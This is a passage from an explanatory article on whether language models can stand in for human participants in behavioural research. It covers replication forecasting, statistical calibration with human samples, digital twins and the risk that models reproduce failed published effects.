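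Part of the drop may come from the design of megastudies. Twenty messages that all encourage vaccination probably have similar effects, so measurement error hides more of the differences between them. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.05 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, even a perfect forecast would correlate with the measured effects at only √(0.0025 / 0.0050) = 0.71. If the true effects varied four times as much, as they might across unrelated experiments, the maximum correlation would be 0.97. A low maximum would affect experts and models alike, which fits their similar results. It also means that a correlation from a mixed archive overstates how well a model can choose between similar messages.

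The researchers surveyed 460 social scientists about how they might use such predictions, then used their archives to assess several uses, including identifying effects that need replication. This last use compares a published effect with a prediction that did not depend on it. If a small study reports d = 0.60 and the model predicts 0.10, the corrected prediction is about 0.05 and the finding is a good candidate for replication. The method would miss a finding like message E, because the model's prediction matches the false result.

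The reanalysis by Shao and colleagues suggests limits on how well this could work. They checked whether GPT-4's predictions agreed with the human data about which of the 156 comparisons were significant. The two agreed on 91 (58%) or 110 (71%), depending on how they estimated the uncertainty of the predictions. Always answering "not significant" would have been right on 93 (60%). The headline score in the rerun by Saynova and colleagues looked similarly modest against a rule that needed no model. However, published findings are a different population from these new experiments, and a prediction could still help rank published findings even if it sorts them poorly into real and false.

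### A thousand people and their agents

The 156 comparisons don't show whether a model fails to reproduce a published effect when people also fail to reproduce it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small scale in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model each person's transcript so that it could answer new questions as that person would. They call these simulated people generative agents.

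The people and their agents answered the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games and took part in five published experiments. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the people did everything twice, two weeks apart, which showed how consistently they repeated their own answers. On the survey, the agents matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own earlier answers. If a person gave the same answer 80% of the time, an agent with that score would match the person 68% of the time.

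The five experiments came from a recent large replication project, and included one on how perceived intent affects blame and one on how fairness affects emotions. The people and the agents reproduced the same four of the five published effects, and the effect sizes in the two groups correlated at 0.98. With only five effects, one very large effect can produce a correlation that high, so the agreement on which effects appeared is more useful.

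The null result on the fifth effect is more informative than most of the null results in the Many Labs 2 reruns, because the agents showed every effect that the people showed. It multiplies the odds in favour of the behaviour account by 8 under the illustrative probabilities given earlier. But this is only one failed effect, and the model may have failed to show it for reasons unrelated to human behaviour. A rerun with fifteen or twenty failed effects would be far more persuasive.

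Agents could predict an experiment's result well and still misrepresent many of the people they represent. The prediction only has to get the average difference between two groups right, and individual errors in opposite directions cancel. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a later study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on.

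### Forecasting replication directly

Researchers can also ask a model to forecast results instead of simulating participants. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts correlated with actual effect sizes at 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy fits the *Bias Cascade* finding that models state results better than their simulated participants reproduce them, though *Bias Cascade* used famous studies and this experiment was new.

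Predicting whether a published claim will replicate is harder. The claims have usually all reached statistical significance, so a forecaster has to separate true from false positives among results that look alike. Replications can also miss small real effects by chance, so even a forecaster who knew every true effect would often be wrong.

Before large language models, *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) trained statistical models on four replication projects in psychology and economics. The models were right about whether a study would replicate for 70% of studies, and for 71% in a further project that was not in their training data. This was similar to the accuracy of prediction markets, in which scientists bet on the outcomes. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual relative effect sizes was 0.38.

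SCORE repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Two teams collected forecasts from people, and three built machine systems, according to the Center for Open Science. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* that the machine systems agreed modestly with human experts' judgements but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. The developers had designed the systems to predict the experts' assessments, so the systems could at best learn what experts find plausible.

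A later public contest used the Brier score to grade forecasts of whether claims would replicate. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. In the first round, ten teams assessed 132 claims and none beat 0.25. In the second, fifteen teams assessed 130 claims and every team's best system beat it, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

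The improvement was modest. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that scores for claims that replicated clustered around 0.6 and mostly overlapped with scores for claims that failed. If half the claims had replicated, and every forecast had been 0.6 for those and 0.5 for the rest, the Brier score would have been (0.16 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.205.

The systems also scored the failed claims too high, as one would expect from forecasters that rely too much on published results. As with results published after a training cutoff, the system cannot have read the replication's result, because the replication does not exist when the system makes its prediction. But the original paper does exist, and its result is usually part of what the system assesses. GPT-4 had no published result to rely on for Ashokkumar and colleagues' newest experiments, which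 may be one reason it ranked them so well.

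## Using models in place of people when the literature may be wrong

A researcher who uses simulated participants to check a published finding has much the same problem as the entrants in the replication contest, because the original paper is probably in the model's training text. If the effect does not replicate in people but the model learned it from the paper, the simulation will show it too, and the agreement will look like independent confirmation.

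Simulated answers can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a study with 40 people per group reports d = 0.60, with a margin of error of about ±0.45. A researcher generates 1,000 simulated answers per group, which also give d = 0.60, and pools them with the human data. The margin shrinks to ±0.09, as if 1,040 people per group had taken part, although only 40 did.

Aher and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model may repeat earlier data if its training text contains results from the same experiment, and said this is hard to prevent. It has since become harder, because newer models may search the web, so a simulated participant could retrieve the paper reporting the experiment before answering. Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers who used GPT-4 to predict survey experiments, raises the web search problem in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025).

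### Two ways to justify a simulation

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two strategies for learning about people from simulated answers. In the heuristic strategy, researchers compare a model with people on some experiments, judge the match close enough, and use the model alone on related ones. In statistical calibration, they combine simulated answers with answers from a sample of people and use the human answers to correct the model's errors.

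The heuristic strategy requires that the training text contain no experiments of the relevant kind. Otherwise the model may match human results from memory, and the match would be little evidence about other experiments. Researchers can avoid this requirement by listing every scenario they care about, such as all combinations of player numbers and stakes in a game, and testing the model on a random sample from the list. The accuracy they measure then applies to the whole list, within sampling error, even if the model has memorised some scenarios.

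The model's errors must also leave the estimated effect unchanged, and even small errors can change it. If a model's answers are 0.15 points too high in the treatment condition and 0.15 too low in the control condition, the average error is zero, but the estimated effect is 0.30 points too large. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

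A model that has learned a failed effect from the original paper violates both conditions. The experiment is in its training text, and the model's errors differ between experimental conditions because it produces a difference that people don't show. If researchers compare the model with the original paper instead of a replication, they will count this error as a success. Hullman and colleagues found that few validation studies considered whether the human results might be wrong.

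Calibration can work even if the model is inaccurate and the original paper was in its training text. It assumes that the human sample comes from the same population as the simulated participants, and that the model did not train on the sample's answers. The sample must also be large enough to measure the model's errors reliably.

### Correcting a failed effect

In the simplest version of calibration, researchers choose the human sample at random and also generate a model prediction for each person in it. For each condition, they calculate:

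corrected average = average model answer + average of (human answer − model answer) in the human sample

The effect is the difference between the two corrected averages. The table works through an invented failed effect on a rating scale.

| | Control | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model answer | 4.00 | 4.40 | 0.40 |
| Average gap, human minus model | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Corrected average | 4.10 | 4.15 | 0.05 |

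The model shows an effect of 0.40 and the gap is −0.35, so the corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. If the model's predictions have the same averages for the human sample as for everyone else, the 0.40 cancels out and the estimate is the effect in the human sample. The predictions change the result only when the sample is unbalanced by chance. For example, if the model predicts high answers for the people who happen to be in the treatment group, the correction would lower that group's average.

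The number of people therefore limits the precision of the estimate. Suppose there are 100 people per condition, and both the human answers and the differences between each person's answer and the model's have a standard deviation of 1. Even with unlimited simulated answers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(2/100) = ±0.28. If the estimate were 0.05, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.33, a range too wide to distinguish a failed effect from a modest real one. Reducing the margin to ±0.05, about the margin in the Many Labs 2 run of the discount question, would take roughly 3,070 people per condition. Calibration can remove a failed effect, but showing that the effect is close to zero still takes a large replication with people.

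If the model predicts individuals poorly, the gaps between its predictions and the human answers can vary more than the answers themselves, and this simple correction is then less precise than using the people alone. A refined version avoids this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight, λ, estimated from the data. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human answers. With the best weight and plenty of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times its human-only value, where r is the correlation between predictions and human answers within a condition. With r = 0.5, 75 people plus the model give the same precision as 100 people alone, but with r = 0.2, it takes 96.

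In the studies that Hullman and colleagues review, adding model predictions to human data improved precision only slightly. One study added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. For a simple average, a gain of that size implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. In another study, which used 100 human responses from large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%.

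### When predictions save money

For randomised experiments, van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive estimators that stay unbiased even if the model's predictions are poor. *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a method that recalibrates and reweights the predictions. Given these guarantees of validity, the remaining question is whether the extra precision is worth the cost.

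*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), the guide to van Loon and Kanopka's software, gives an example with a $5,000 budget in which each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on people would pay for 1,000 of them and give a standard error of 0.0595. The recommended design has 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, each with one prediction for each condition, and gives a standard error of 0.0431. Achieving that with people alone would take about 1,900 of them and cost about $9,500.

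The saving is large because the example uses invented data, in which predictions correlate with people's answers at about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other. At a correlation of 0.20, the same design would be equivalent to a study of at most about 1,010 people, saving around $50. As a rough guide, van Loon and Kanopka expect a modest benefit above 0.3 and a large one above 0.7. They recommend measuring the correlation in a small pilot before planning the main study.

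An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can still be off. In another of the guide's invented examples, the true effect is 0.30. Data from the 200 people alone give an estimate of 0.50, and adding 1,000 simulated participants changes it to 0.18. Both margins of error include the true value.

Companies that run many experiments would like to learn a correction from old ones and apply it to new ones without recruiting anyone. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test of this on experiments from the media site Upworthy. After a simple linear correction, the predicted effects still differed from the human effects in held-out experiments. The post concludes that calibration can work with the right method, but that more predictions never remove the bias. A correction learned from other experiments also suits effects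 that failed to replicate poorly. Multiplying by 0.52, the factor that suited GPT-4 on the archive of survey experiments, reduces an effect of 0.40 only to 0.21.

### Digital twins

The benefit of calibration depends on how well models predict individuals, and digital twins should predict them better than other simulated participants do. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, preferences and reasoning. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. One of these studies was the writing task about lack of control that Fan later repeated with Llama.

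The table compares the twins with simpler prompts. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the model's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a seven-point scale, a model that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
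| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra information improved the ranking of people more than it improved the individual predictions. For a typical outcome, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. They describe five distortions:

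- The twins varied too little. Their answers had a smaller spread than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of their own human counterparts.
- They relied on stereotypes, with answers closer to those from demographic details alone than to those of the people they represented.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
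- They leaned towards certain opinions, including more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm.
- They were too rational and knew too much. They failed to show the attraction effect, for example, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

Well-known experiments were an exception to the last distortion. The twins showed a strong default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic published version of the experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic version was in the training text, and report that the twins generally followed the literature when it made a clear prediction. The literature account predicts this pattern, which suggests that twins would also show a famous effect that had failed to replicate, however much information about each person the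 prompt contained.

Researchers relying on intuition may miss such errors. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the average results of five of the experiments for both people and twins. The human effect fell within the margin of error of their predictions in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

Twins that predict individuals poorly could still estimate the effect of a treatment well. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) draws a parallel with convenience samples, such as volunteers recruited online, which differ from the general population but often show similar treatment effects. Results also depend on the personal details in the prompt. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from people's unless the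 prompts gave realistic starting opinions.

Part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal information, plus up to 650 people's answers to the question it was tested on. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. At 0.29, predictions would increase the effective number of participants by at most about 9%.

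Repeating a simulation does not show whether it is right. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and with 21 simulated samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary from their research centre, reports that the rate of consistency from wave to wave was 0.59 when a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, 0.86 when the model first created varied personas and then expanded them into a sample, and 0.87 for people. However, agreement with the human answers averaged below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. A simulation could likewise show a failed effect every week, and that consistency would not be evidence that the effect exists in people.

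### Training on people's answers

If a model learned a failed effect from published conclusions, training it on participants' actual answers might remove the effect. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on SocSci210, their collection of answers from 210 survey experiments, and measured the distance between the simulated and human distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. On 40 experiments left out of training, fine-tuning reduced their best model's distance from 0.205 to 0.151. Random guessing scored 0.203, and resampling the human data gave 0.125, a realistic best score. Fine-tuning therefore achieved about two thirds of the realistically possible improvement.

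Some features of SocSci210 should discourage models from showing effects that people don't. Its median experiment had nearly 2,000 participants. When an experiment found no effect, the model trains on two similar sets of answers instead of an abstract that reports a difference. But Kolluri and colleagues did not test the models on effects that failed to replicate, so we don't know whether this works.

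Their distance measure could also miss the problem. If responses on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, an effect of d = 0.2 shifts the average by only 0.05, a third of the remaining distance. The errors might be the same in both conditions and cancel out, but the distance alone cannot show whether they do. Fine-tuning may also not erase what a model learned in pretraining. CENTAUR, for example, still underestimated how much a few changed words altered people's moral judgements.

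According to Kolluri and colleagues, the training data for another project, Be.FM, included the titles and abstracts of 2,703 behavioural science papers along with people's answers. Abstracts report conclusions, so any effects among them that failed to replicate would reinforce the errors that fine-tuning should remove.

To test the remedy, researchers could fine-tune a model on individual answers from large replications, leaving out some of the effects that failed to replicate. The model would have learned something general about how people respond if it stopped showing the omitted effects too, while still showing effects that do replicate. If it stopped showing only the failed effects it was trained on, it might just have memorised the newer results.

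### Known failures as a check

Researchers can test a model on effects that are known to have failed to replicate before trusting it with a new question, even without fine-tuning it. The closest precedent is from Saynova and colleagues, who used models' answers to predict which studies would replicate. The same comparison can test a model if the studies' replication results are already available. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, proposes a low-cost early quality check, though for opinion surveys.

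The check should include both effects that replicated and effects that did not, from studies similar to the planned one in topic and format. Researchers should try several wordings of each study and express effects in human standard deviations, so that a narrow spread in the model's answers does not inflate them. Prompts should not name the effect, because naming it produced some effects in Bose's experiments. Researchers should also test any persona separately, since a one-sentence persona could reverse an effect.

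The five failed effects in the Many Labs 2 reruns are too few to show that a model rarely reproduces failed effects. A model that showed none of the five could still show up to 45% of failed effects in general, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it showed none of 20, the upper limit would be 14%.

Failing the check is more informative than passing it, because a model may pass by recalling the replications. The SCORE replications help with this problem because their results appeared only in 2026. A model with an earlier training cutoff could have been trained on the original claims but not on the published replication results. Researchers would have to select the claims that they can test with text.

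As simpler safeguards, Schröder and colleagues recommend varying the prompts, comparing several models, recording every prompt, model version and setting, and checking the output against a small set of human data. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a guide for market researchers, adds that prompts can make simulated answers more varied only in ways the researcher has chosen, so the answers miss unexpected differences that a human sample would reveal.

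### Pilot studies and choosing between interventions

Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists against using models as participants, but accept them for brainstorming, pilot testing and refining materials. Defenders of simulation also support using models in early-stage work. For example, Hewitt says in Miller's article that he would simulate an experiment on trust in vaccines before running it, to supplement his own intuition. He argues that accuracy matters less when the model only helps to choose conditions or word a question, because the results still come from people.

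Models are also well suited to choosing between interventions, because the choice depends more on the order of the effects than on their size. If a model doubles every effect, the best intervention still ranks first. Hullman and colleagues warn that finding the best intervention this way is difficult when most ideas don't work and the real effects are small. In one set of simulations they cite, the model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two errors were among the smaller effects.

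Statistical significance is a poor way to select simulated results. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate designs would work on people. If GPT-4 found significant results as often as it did in the 156 published experiments, it would find them for about 9 of the 10 working designs and 65 of the other 90. Keeping only the designs with significant results would raise the share of working designs from 10% to just 12%.

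Ranking designs by predicted effect makes better use of the simulation, but it can discard good ones, and researchers won't notice because they never test them on people. A researcher who can afford to test five of twenty messages could choose the model's top four and pick the fifth at random from the rest. Over many studies, the random choices would show how often the model rejects messages that work.

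The blog post *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) is generally sceptical of simulated participants, but describes them as promising for exploring possible effects and planning sample sizes. Planning sample sizes this way is risky when the simulated effects are inflated, because researchers who trust them will recruit too few people, as they would if they trusted inflated published effects.

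Some pilot studies use models without trying to predict the result. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has models answer a questionnaire and write out their reasoning, then checks the reasoning for signs that different demographic groups would interpret a question differently. If a model has learned an effect that failed to replicate, this does little harm, because the researchers don't use the simulated outcome. The reasoning may still mislead them, since models sometimes leave out what influenced their answers, as Hullman and colleagues note.

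Hullman and colleagues also suggest simulating published findings to decide which to replicate first, giving priority to those that do not reappear. This use is the most vulnerable if the literature account is right, because failed effects that a model learned from papers would reappear and get low priority. Simulating each finding again with new wording and an invented scenario would help. If the effect appeared only with the original wording, the model might be relying on the published study, and the finding should get higher priority.
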